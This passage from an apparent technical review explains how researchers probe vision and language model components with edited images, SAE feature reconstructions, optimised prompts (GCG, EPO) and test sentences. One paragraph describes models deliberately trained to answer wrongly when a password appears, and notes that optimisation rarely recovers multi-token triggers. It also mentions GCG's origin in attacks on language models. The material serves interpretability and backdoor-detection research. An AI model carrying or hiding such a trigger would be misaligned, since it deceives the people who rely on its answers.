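The first bracket is what the image adds to the prediction, and the second is what the instruction adds. Suppose the three predictions for one number in the latent are 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with the image alone and 0.6 with both. Setting *s*₁ = 1.5 and *s*₂ = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.4, so the instruction contributes more than the image although its bracket is smaller. A higher *s*₁ keeps the result closer to the original but weakens the edit, and Brooks and colleagues measured this trade-off over a range of settings. For a probing experiment, it seems best to fix *s*₁ and *s*₂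 before looking at any activations, to avoid the temptation to adjust them until the activation changes.

### What the researcher has to supply

Unlike feature visualisation, testing with written prompts requires only the value of *f*(*x*), not its gradient, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret, as long as the model returns a score. But it tests only ideas that someone already has. A researcher who hasn't thought that a leash might matter will discover this from a hundred pictures of dogs only by luck. The ideas usually have to come from exemplars or optimised images. The agent in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, for instance, can retrieve exemplars as well as generate and edit images.

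The generator also adds things the prompt didn't mention. "A dog in a park" may come with an owner and a leash, since photographs of dogs in parks often include them. It may also draw rare things badly. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* lists the quality of generated images as a limit on its results for rare or unusual concepts. If a component responds to one species of warbler and the generator draws a generic small bird, a low activation is not evidence that the component ignores that species.

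One picture per condition is therefore not enough. A reasonable test of "leash" might use ten prompts for dogs with a leash and ten for dogs without, and vary the breed, the light and the place. The same places should appear in both groups, because comparing leashed dogs in parks with unleashed dogs in kitchens would not separate the effect of the leash from the effect of the park. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, the prompts within each group similarly keep the attribute constant and vary the rest, and the images meant to score low still contain the main object.

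Neutral controls are useful too. Images of empty parks and kitchens show the activation when neither the dog nor the leash is present. Images of dogs with a scarf or a ball show whether adding any object, not just a leash, raises the activation.

Varied pictures make the conclusion more general, but they also make the activations noisier. Edited pairs help with this because each picture is compared only with its own edited version. Here are invented activations for five photographs in which an edit has a small effect:

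| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Edited | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the ten activations came from ten unrelated pictures, the difference between the means would have a standard error of 1.6, and a difference of 1.0 would be unconvincing. With edited pairs, the standard error is about 0.05.

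### A unit that needs both a dog and a leash

Suppose that a unit has an average activation of 8.0 for a dog with a leash, 1.0 for a dog alone, 0.5 for a leash alone and 0.3 for neither. Its exemplars all show dogs on leashes. Someone who looks at them might well write "dog", and every exemplar would fit. In a dataset where nearly all dogs wear leashes, a unit that responds to any dog could have the same exemplars, and so could a unit that responds to any leash. The four conditions separate them:

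| Unit | Dog with leash | Dog alone | Leash alone | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented unit | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Any dog | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Any leash | 8.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Either one | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.3 | −7.7 |

The interaction measures how much the effect of the leash depends on the dog. With a dog in the picture, adding a leash raises the invented unit's activation by 8.0 − 1.0 = 7.0. Without a dog, it raises it by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The interaction is 7.0 − 0.2 = 6.8. If the two effects added up, a dog with a leash would give 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is 6.8 less than the actual 8.0.

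This unit should be described as something like "dog on a leash". But a large interaction does not prove that the network computes a special dog-on-a-leash property. A unit that adds 7 for a dog and 7 for a leash, subtracts 6 and sets negative results to zero would give 8 for both, 1 for either alone and 0 for neither. Its interaction is 6, though it only adds evidence and applies a threshold. The four conditions also do not show that the dog has to be *on* the leash. Testing that would require a fifth condition, with the leash lying beside the dog.

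*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tested its agent on ten artificial detectors with two attributes each, such as a bench detector whose attributes are a wooden bench and a beach setting. Five detectors needed both attributes together, and the agent found both for four of them (80%), while an agent that did not retest its conclusions never found both. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both for only one detector in five (20%), probably because it stopped after finding one. With so few detectors, these percentages are rough. A full set of conditions would catch this mistake, as the last row of the table shows, because each attribute alone gives a high activation.

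### What an edit establishes

If the same image always gives the same activation, and the activation falls from 8.0 to 1.0 after an edit that removes a dog's leash, then some difference between the two images caused the fall. To attribute it to the leash, the researcher also has to show that nothing else relevant changed. Even then, the result has been shown only for these pictures and this way of removing the leash. Removing the leash tests whether it is necessary for the high activation in this scene, and adding one to another dog tests whether it is sufficient in that scene. Neither edit shows whether a harness would activate the unit just as strongly.

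*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) distinguishes two procedures that are both called "counterfactual". In one, the researcher intervenes on a chosen factor and observes the effect on the output. In the other, the researcher searches for a similar image that gets a different output, then checks which factors changed. The second can mislead, since a factor may change only because that makes the real cause more likely. For example, if a unit responds to leashes, a search for a similar picture with a low activation might move a dog indoors, where dogs rarely wear leashes, and "outdoors" would look like a cause of the unit's activation.

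When a user changes one attribute of an image, *Causal-Adapter* (2025) also updates every attribute that depends causally on it. If its causal model included the relevant link, making a face older might also turn the hair grey. The edited image would correctly show how the person would look, but it would not help someone find out whether a component responds to wrinkles or to grey hair, because both would have changed.

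### How often editors fail

The best recent measurements for this purpose are probably those of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, who have since added newer models. They gave 16 editors three successive instructions for each of 572 real images. The instructions asked, for instance, to remove a door or to change an aeroplane's colour. An object detector and a vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded. Consistency, on a scale up to 100, compares image features of the background and of untouched objects before and after. Some of the results were:

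| Editor | First edit succeeds | All three edits succeed | Consistency after first edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 37.4% | 2.8% | 76.9 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 60.0% | 16.6% | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.9% | 22.6% | 84.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1% | 38.4% | 81.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 73.9% | 38.6% | 93.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2% | 40.1% | 94.5 |

Image-editing models have improved a lot since InstructPix2Pix, but even good ones failed about a quarter of the time on the first edit. Later models, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) includes in its comparison, may do better.

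An ignored instruction makes a real effect look smaller. Removing the leash from the invented unit's pictures should lower the activation by 7.0. If the editor leaves the leash in a quarter of the pictures and nobody notices, the average drop is 5.25. At InstructPix2Pix's success rate, the average drop would be 2.6. Success also depends on the kind of edit. Chen and colleagues found that Nano Banana handled colour and material fairly well but changed positions and counts poorly. The table is also a reason not to chain edits. To get a picture with neither the dog nor the leash, it is safer to request both removals together, start each attempt from the original and check the results strictly, or to find a real photograph of the empty scene.

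Unintended changes are worse, because they can create a false effect. GPT-Image-1 tends to beautify the whole picture. Its first edit changed the average visual quality score by 2.27, compared with 0.22 for GPT-Image-1.5. A component that responds to warm light or smooth skin would react to this beautification whatever the instruction was. *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement* (2026) addresses a similar fault in Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, where a request to adjust only the tone or brightness can also alter what the picture shows.

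Some benchmarks for image editors count unintended changes differently from how an experimenter would. The consistency test in *GEditBench v2* (2026) ignores the edited object and checks only the rest of the picture, including for spillover of colour and lighting, so it would miss a change in a dog's posture when its leash was removed. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) checks the edited object too, and counts a change of shape as a fault when the instruction was to change the colour. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) does not penalise direct physical consequences, such as lamps that come on when an edit turns day into night. That suits someone who wants a believable picture, but in a test of whether a component responds to darkness, the lamps could also explain the response.

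Finally, the edited picture may no longer look like a real photograph. The editor might erase half the leash, or leave a hand gripping nothing. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) requires visual counterfactuals to be both photorealistic and causally informative. These requirements are connected because if the activation drops in response to a smear where the leash was, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the leash itself.

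### Checking the edits

A person or a model other than the component under study has to confirm that the edit worked. Chen and colleagues use the object detector alone, with simple rules about the boxes it draws, to decide whether an object has disappeared or moved. For colours, materials and text, the detector cuts out the relevant area and the vision-language model judges it. This method agreed with human raters in 81.3% of cases, compared with 75.2% for the vision-language model alone. The raters agreed with each other in 85.5% of cases, so the automatic check is close to a person's. A researcher with only twenty pairs can check them by eye. The checker should not be closely related to the network under study, because if both misread a strap as a leash, the check will miss the error.

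Failed edits are often worth retrying. In *Making Image Editing Easier via Adaptive Task Reformulation with Agentic Executions*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) corrected failures by presenting the task differently to the same editor. The decision to retry or discard an edit should depend only on how the picture looks. A researcher who retries whenever the activation fails to drop will end up with edits that all seem to confirm the hypothesis.

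Unintended change is fairly easy to measure if there is a mask of the area that the edit was supposed to affect. *PICABench* (2025) takes the mean squared difference (MSE) between the two images over all pixels outside the mask and converts it to decibels. With brightness from 0 to 1, the formula is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE),

and higher is better. In one comparison, Nano Banana Pro scored 22.55 overall and Qwen-Image-Edit 20.14, which correspond to typical differences of about 0.07 and 0.10 per pixel in areas that should have stayed the same. Some of the edits change the state of the whole scene, which probably lowers these averages.

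Whether a difference of 0.07 matters depends on its pattern. In the earlier linear component, which has 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, random differences of 0.07 would typically move the activation by about 0.3. If every difference had the same sign as its weight, the activation would move by more than 100. A systematic shift in colour could therefore do much more harm than scattered errors of the same size, even though both would give the same PSNR.

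A neutral edit can be used to estimate how much of a drop in activation comes from the editing itself. Suppose removing the leash lowers the activation from 8.0 to 1.0, while removing a bench of about the same size from the same photograph lowers it to 7.4. Then roughly 0.6 of the 7.0 drop may come from the editing, which leaves 6.4 for the leash.

Confining the edit to part of the image also helps preserve the rest. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) guided InstructPix2Pix with a mask and raised its preservation score from 0.792 to 0.927, while the score for the requested change rose slightly, from 0.318 to 0.334. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) also reports fewer unintended changes when the method first locates the region to edit and then preserves the latent outside it.

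The last check is to repeat the edit with several seeds, since one seed may give a clean removal while another also changes the dog's face. Extra seeds don't replace extra photographs, because four photographs with five seeds each give twenty pairs but show only four dogs.

### Covering and pasting

Older ways of editing an image are cruder, but they leave every pixel outside the edited area unchanged. Covering something with a grey square, as Zeiler and Fergus did, is certain to remove it, but also adds a grey square and hides whatever else was in that area. A square large enough to cover the leash would hide some of the dog, and it could not show whether the leash's colour or its shape matters. Placing a square of the same size elsewhere in the picture gives some idea of how much of the effect comes from the square itself.

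Copy-paste edits add something to an image instead. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) used them to check what synthetic images seemed to show. It optimised patterns that caused a particular wrong label, looked for motifs that resembled real objects, and pasted photographs of those objects into other photographs to see whether the label changed. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search with a method called SNAFUE, which found hundreds of easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier without a person choosing the objects.

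A pasted leash is a real leash, but it has hard edges and the wrong shadows, and may hang in mid-air. An instruction-guided editor can attach the leash to the collar and match the light, but it may also change other parts of the image. The methods have different flaws, so agreement between them is good evidence. If covering the leash, editing it out and pasting one onto another dog all move the activation as expected, a single artefact such as a grey square, a beautified background or a hard edge is unlikely to explain all three results.

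### Amplifying a feature and drawing the result

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) reverses the experiment by changing an SAE feature inside the network and then generating an image that matches the changed activations. The paper does this because two features can be active on the same photographs, and even the same patches, yet represent different things. For example, one may represent whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

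They worked with two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which represent each of an image's 256 patches by 1,024 numbers. An SAE describes each patch with 16,384 features, of which about 32 are active. If a feature has activation *z* on a patch and its direction is *w*, the patch's numbers *h* become

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1)*zw*.

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature and γ = 2 doubles it. For example, if *h* had two numbers instead of 1,024, with *h* = (4, 5), *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = 5, removing the feature would give (1, 1) and doubling it would give (7, 9). The formula adds only the difference to the original numbers, which keeps out the SAE's errors in rebuilding a patch.

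Gu and colleagues change only the patches where the feature is most active, choosing at least four and enough to account for 80% of its total activation. The changed patches pass through the rest of the network, and a separate decoder, already trained to turn such patches into images, produces the edited image. In one case, the feature seemed from the photographs to respond to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. When Gu and colleagues amplified the feature, the tail became whiter.

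To find out whether such pictures help in general, they randomly selected 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network, after excluding those that were inactive, active too often or active mostly on backgrounds. For each feature they chose five pairs of new photographs, 5,000 pairs in all. The two photographs in a pair looked very similar to the network overall, but the feature was strongly active on only one of them. GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model, had to say which. Guessing would score 50%. The evidence it received was a written description based on the top exemplars, the exemplars themselves ("top"), photographs with low activations ("low"), or reconstructions with the feature suppressed and amplified ("rec."), in these combinations:

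| Dataset and network | Description | Top | Top + rec. | Top + low | Top + low + rec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
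| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the top and low photographs helped in seven of the eight settings, but the average gain was only 1.0 percentage point. Adding low photographs to the top ones gained 5.0 points on average and requires no SAE intervention or decoder. With 5,000 pairs, chance alone can move an accuracy of 74% by about 0.6 points, so the consistency across settings is stronger evidence than any single gain. On ImageNet with DINOv3, reconstructions lowered the accuracy both times.

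The benefit also depends on the evaluator seeing the images. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues had the model first condense the evidence into one sentence. Adding reconstructions to the top and low photographs then barely changed the accuracy, which was 67.3% without them and 67.1% with them. When the model saw the images directly, adding reconstructions raised the accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. One sentence is apparently too short to convey what the reconstructions add, which is a problem for anyone who wants written descriptions.

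A more important check is to put the reconstructed image back through the network. If the picture shows what the feature responds to, an image drawn with the feature amplified should activate it more. For features of single patches, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, the decoder may have drawn a change that the feature doesn't respond to, or changed other things that cancelled its effect.

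The figure was better, 87.0%, for features of the token that summarises the whole image. The decoder cannot produce an image from this token, so Gu and colleagues trace each of its features back to the patch features that support it and change those together. They compared this with a simpler method that moves the patches directly along the gradient. At one fairly strong setting, the gradient method raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the network, but the picture collapsed, and when they fed it back in, the feature was 18.5 lower than for the unchanged reconstruction. With 256 patch features, their own method raised the target by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after the picture was fed back in.

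A reconstruction is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they still need to be tested on real photographs. For the tail feature, the obvious test is to whiten the tail in an ordinary photograph of a perched bird, without changing the pose, and measure the feature again.

Researchers can also suppress a feature and look at the classifier's output instead of a picture. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an aircraft classifier, suppressing the feature either at the position where it is most active or at all 49 positions. It compares the results with two controls: suppressing a random feature, and passing the activations through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) without suppressing anything. The second control matters because the SAE's own errors can change the output.

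## Finding, synthesising and editing text for language model components

Researchers can also retrieve, synthesise and edit passages of text as inputs for language models. Text is easier to edit than images, because a researcher can replace one word without changing any other character, but it is harder to optimise, because words are discrete and one cannot be changed gradually into another.

### Activations at tokens

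A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token. A component has an activation at every token, so an exemplar is a passage with one or more marked tokens.

In models that predict the next token, such as Gemma and Pythia, each activation depends only on the token itself and the text before it. A component therefore has the same activation at "bank" in "the bank refused the loan" and in "the bank was muddy", because the words that settle the meaning come later. This is easy to forget when reading a whole passage. (BERT is different, since it uses the text on both sides of a token.)

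Tokens correspond only roughly to words. The same word usually has different tokens with and without a capital letter, and a rare or misspelt word may be split into several.

Components also differ in how widely their activity spreads across a text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) sorts 205 SAE features by how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and how local their activity is. A feature for question marks is active at single tokens, but a feature for French can stay active through a whole paragraph. A reader may learn very little about the French feature from the token where it is most active.

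### Exemplars in a feature browser

Many researchers first look a feature up on Neuronpedia, a public website that covers SAE features of several open models. A feature's page typically shows a short machine-written description, the passages that activate the feature most (with the active tokens highlighted), a histogram of its activations, and the output tokens the feature makes more likely.

A feature's description may mix what activates the feature with what the feature does to the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, point out that some of Neuronpedia's descriptions are based only on activating passages, while others also draw on the output tokens. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has the description "Game balance and nerfs". Liu and colleagues found that text about game mechanics activates this feature, and that it promotes the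 words "balance" and "nerf".

The passages come from a fairly small collection of text. For the Gemma 2 2B features that Liu and colleagues studied, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or 4.7 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would be active about 47 times in that collection.

When reading the passages, it helps to compare the marked tokens first and the contexts second. *SAEVerbalizer* gives three examples where this works well:

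- Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the most active token is always "forever".
- Another feature is active on "gu" at the start of unrelated words, such as "guarana" and "gucci".
- A third is active on "lively", whether the passage is about a debate, some music or a place.

If the marked token stays the same while the contexts vary, the simplest description is the token itself, but the contexts may also have something in common. *SAEExplainer* discusses a feature previously described as "third-person singular verbs". Sentences written to fit that description did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

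### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

A researcher can synthesise an image by changing its pixels slightly at each step, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token prompts. Some early attempts optimised the token embeddings continuously, as one would pixels, and then replaced each one with the nearest real token, but this replacement can remove most of the activation.

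Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and co-authors devised in 2023 for attacks on language models, uses the gradient only to suggest swaps. If *g* is the gradient of *f* with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token *a* with token *b* at that position should change the activation by about

(*w*_b − *w*_a) · *g*,

where *w*_a and *w*_b are the two embeddings. A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

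The estimate assumes that *f* changes linearly between the two embeddings, so it can be inaccurate when they are far apart. Suppose that *g* = (2, −1) and the current token has the embedding (1, 1). A candidate at (3, 1) has an estimated gain of 4, and one at (1, −1) has an estimated gain of 2. When the researcher runs the two new prompts through the model, the actual gains might be 0.5 and 1.8. GCG therefore randomly samples candidates from the top of the ranking, runs each candidate prompt through the model, and keeps the one with the best measured result.

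The gradient is a noisy guide to which token swaps will raise an activation, but it occasionally finds a very good one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the gradient's ranking on 50 SAE features. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. The gradient also underestimated some tokens that would have helped, mostly punctuation and formatting.

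### Keeping the text readable

A search for activation alone usually ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a fluency term to GCG and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt *t*, EPO maximises

*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − λ*C*(*t*).

Here *C*(*t*) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the prompt, where *p* is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low *C*. Stretches of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average *C* of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat text with a *C* below 6 as reasonably normal.

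Two of their prompts for a neuron in Pythia-12B show what λ does. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A jumble of symbols ending in "example," has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With λ = 0.1 the jumble wins, by 9.34 to 6.99. With λ = 1 the readable prompt wins, by 3.86 to 2.00. The changeover is at about λ = 0.6 for this pair, but it would be different for other components, so EPO searches with eight values of λ at once:

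1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of *L* to shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and replace one token in each copy with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model, and for each λ keep the copy with the highest *L*.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, keep only one prompt and restart from it, to escape dead ends.

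The method tests 76,800 prompts in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It produces a set of prompts that range from readable ones with moderate activation to unreadable ones with high activation.

The Pythia neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" activated it especially strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Hardly anyone writes such combinations, so a corpus search would probably miss them. But Thompson and colleagues note that many other prompts give activations of up to 5, and the optimised prompts reveal little about those.

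The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that no input activates a component strongly.

Optimised prompts do not always do better than text from a corpus. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts for this neuron produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But when Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that matched random directions in the model's activations, and required a cross-entropy below 6, passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than the optimised prompts.

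### Larger comparisons

EPO swaps one token at a time, so it gets stuck when two tokens have to change together. Graham and colleagues tried two remedies. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes variations. In EPO-Inpainting, the search pauses every 15 rounds and freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, then rewrites the other tokens.

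They compared the methods on 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They divided each activation by the highest one on record for that feature in a corpus:

| Source of the text | Mean relative activation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the description and exemplars | 0.45 |
| Exemplars from the corpus | 0.85 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
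| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |

These averages are not very trustworthy. One exemplar scored 35, which should be impossible if the corpus maximum was measured in the same way, so the divisor must be wrong for some features. Counting how often one method beats another avoids this problem. EPO-Inpainting clearly beat the exemplars, scoring higher on 96.9% of features. Its advantage over plain EPO is fairly uncertain, because it scored higher on only 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 50.5%.

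Some of the prompts corrected a mistaken description. For one feature, both GPT-4o and the description on Neuronpedia were wrong, and the optimised prompts showed that it mostly responds to the number "1". Another feature's exemplars suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the names of famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

Cardoso and colleagues ranked the methods differently. Their method, ADAPT, first builds prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability, then alternates between gradient-based and model-generated swaps. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and than EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas in the comparison by Graham and colleagues EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The rankings probably differ mainly because Cardoso and colleagues counted all prompts, readable or not. They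 also gave GCG six independent attempts per feature.

They doubt that fluency helps at all. On a set of mostly difficult features, raising the fluency penalty lowered the activations. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the right pattern. Adding the penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, but prompts with higher activations tended to get better ones (a correlation of 0.65).

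This is good evidence that unreadable prompts can still contain the pattern. But the raters saw a description and exemplars of each feature next to the prompts, so they were recognising a pattern they already knew. Someone who had only the prompt might need it to be readable. Graham and colleagues also want fluent prompts because such prompts are more likely to occur when people use the model.

Optimisation is worst at finding phrases. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared, then searched for text that produced the wrong answers. A one-token password turned up in 5.1% of EPO's results, but passwords of two or three tokens never did, because the search gets no reward for finding only part of a password. It could miss a component that responds only to a complete phrase for the same reason.

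When the target is an output token, the search can succeed trivially by inserting the token itself. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO had inserted the word it was supposed to make more likely. Thompson and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any prompt that contained the target word.

### Trying every token in a short template

If a component responds to particular tokens, a simpler method is to try every token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues put each token into the gap in a short template, such as "The ___", and measure the activation. Their simplest template is the marker that opens a text, followed by the token, which gives 255,994 two-token sequences for Gemma 2 2B. The method ranks the whole vocabulary by activation and requires neither a corpus nor a gradient.

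They tested it on 100 SAE features as part of an interpretability agent called DAFI. The agent writes a description of each feature from the evidence and revises it. To score a description, a language model writes prompts that fit it and similar prompts that fall just outside it. Coverage, *A*, is the percentage of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and rejection, *B*, is the percentage of non-fitting prompts that don't. The Input score is their harmonic mean, 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*), which is high only when both *A* and *B* are high.

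| Starting evidence | Coverage | Rejection | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus examples, first description | 83.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Corpus examples, after revision | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Short template, first description | 68.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| Short template, after revision | 84.8 | 92.6 | 88.5 |

Starting from Neuronpedia's corpus examples was better by 9.4 points, and revision reduced the gap to 2.9. The remaining gap comes entirely from coverage. Perhaps some tokens activate a feature on their own but not in an ordinary sentence, so a description based on them predicts activations that don't occur.

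The short template requires fewer tokens than a corpus search for a few features, but more for many. The first scan processes about 512,000 tokens and serves every feature. With an average share of the later scans, one feature takes about 595,000 tokens, 87.4% fewer than the 4.7 million in Neuronpedia's corpus. All 100 features together take 8.8 million, 86.2% more than the corpus. On these figures, a corpus search requires fewer tokens from about 51 features onward. But the average is misleading, because only five of the 100 features needed any later scans. If Neuronpedia already covers the feature, someone else has already run the corpus search.

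A short template mainly leaves out context. For one feature in layer 18, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it when placed after the opening marker. With the template "Despite ___", 39 of them did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to respond to something good that follows "despite". A scan can find this only if the agent thinks of trying "Despite", just as a researcher has to think of a leash before asking an image generator to draw one.

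Features that depend on a whole passage are even harder to find with this scan. Those that Graham and colleagues collected include features for repetition and for text that reads like fiction, and a single token in a template can't show either. The scan also leaves out words that span several tokens, and it gives no context to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank".

The method can also find tokens that the corpus examples leave out. For another feature in layer 18, Neuronpedia's 45 examples mostly showed the English word "the". The scan found 22 other tokens, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nel" and "nei", which mean "in the". The description "Italian prepositional articles" then scored 100% for both coverage and rejection. But "InThe" activated the feature most strongly in the scan, at 40.25, compared with 15.25 for "nel". A description can evidently get a perfect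 Input score and still omit the input that activates the feature most, because the score tests only prompts that fit the description or come close to it.

### Test sentences and minimal edits

A language model can also write whole sentences to test a description. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. The controls matter most when the exemplars share a subject. For example, the first description of one feature was knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the revised description was informal French phrasing in that kind of text. English sentences about troubleshooting would be the obvious controls, since they keep the subject and change the language.

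*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of descriptions that such tests narrowed. Neuronpedia described a feature of Qwen3-4b as English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature turned out to respond to "can't", and sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all. A feature of Gemma 2 2B responded to locks in program code, which stop two processes from using the same data at once. The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate it, so the word "lock" alone was not enough.

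Sentences written to activate a feature tend to activate it less than real exemplars do. In the comparison by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4o's prompts reached only about half the exemplars' average activation, even though the model had both the description and the exemplars. A weak response is therefore not enough to reject a description. It is fairer to compare the written sentences with their controls than with the text in the corpus that activates the feature most.

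A minimal edit makes the comparison tighter by changing one thing in a sentence and keeping the rest:

- **One word.** Thompson and colleagues automated this by trying 32 replacements for each token in a prompt. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the exact token matters. If only some replacements do, several tokens would serve. In one neuron from layer 2, only tokens near the end of the prompt mattered, while a neuron in layer 17 also depended on earlier ones.
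- **The order.** "Despite flawless" and "flawless despite" contain the same words, but only in the first can "despite" affect the activation at "flawless".
- **The context.** The researcher keeps the marked token and changes the text before it, as with the lock in program code and the lock on a door.

In a model that predicts the next token, changing the text after the marked token should not change the activation at that token. This is a useful check, because if the activation does change, the code probably has a mistake, such as reading the activation at the wrong position.

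Sometimes the edit has to preserve the meaning and change only the wording. *UNMASK* (2026) studies classifiers that judge, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts another. One feature responds to extreme words in both sentences, such as "always" in the first and "never" in the second. In one pair, the first sentence said that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, then described "all" the temples of two other types. The second said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take that form. The sentences still contradict each other after "all" is removed from the first, so a classifier that understands them should give the same answer. However, the complete edit switched off four features at once, so if the answer changed, we could not tell which feature was responsible.

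### Deciding between three descriptions

Suppose that a feature's exemplars all come from local news about a riverside town. They all contain the word "bank", discuss money, and mention a river. The descriptions "the word *bank*", "finance", and "money near a river" all fit, and four sentences are enough to distinguish them. The last column gives the highest activation at any token, because a finance feature might be active at "wages" instead of "bank".

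| Sentence | The word "bank" | Finance | Money near a river | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She took her wages across the river to the bank. | high | high | high | 8.6 |
| She took her wages across the street to the bank. | high | high | low | 8.5 |
| She took her canoe across the river to the bank. | high | low | low | 6.9 |
| She took her wages across the river to the lender. | low | high | high | 0.3 |

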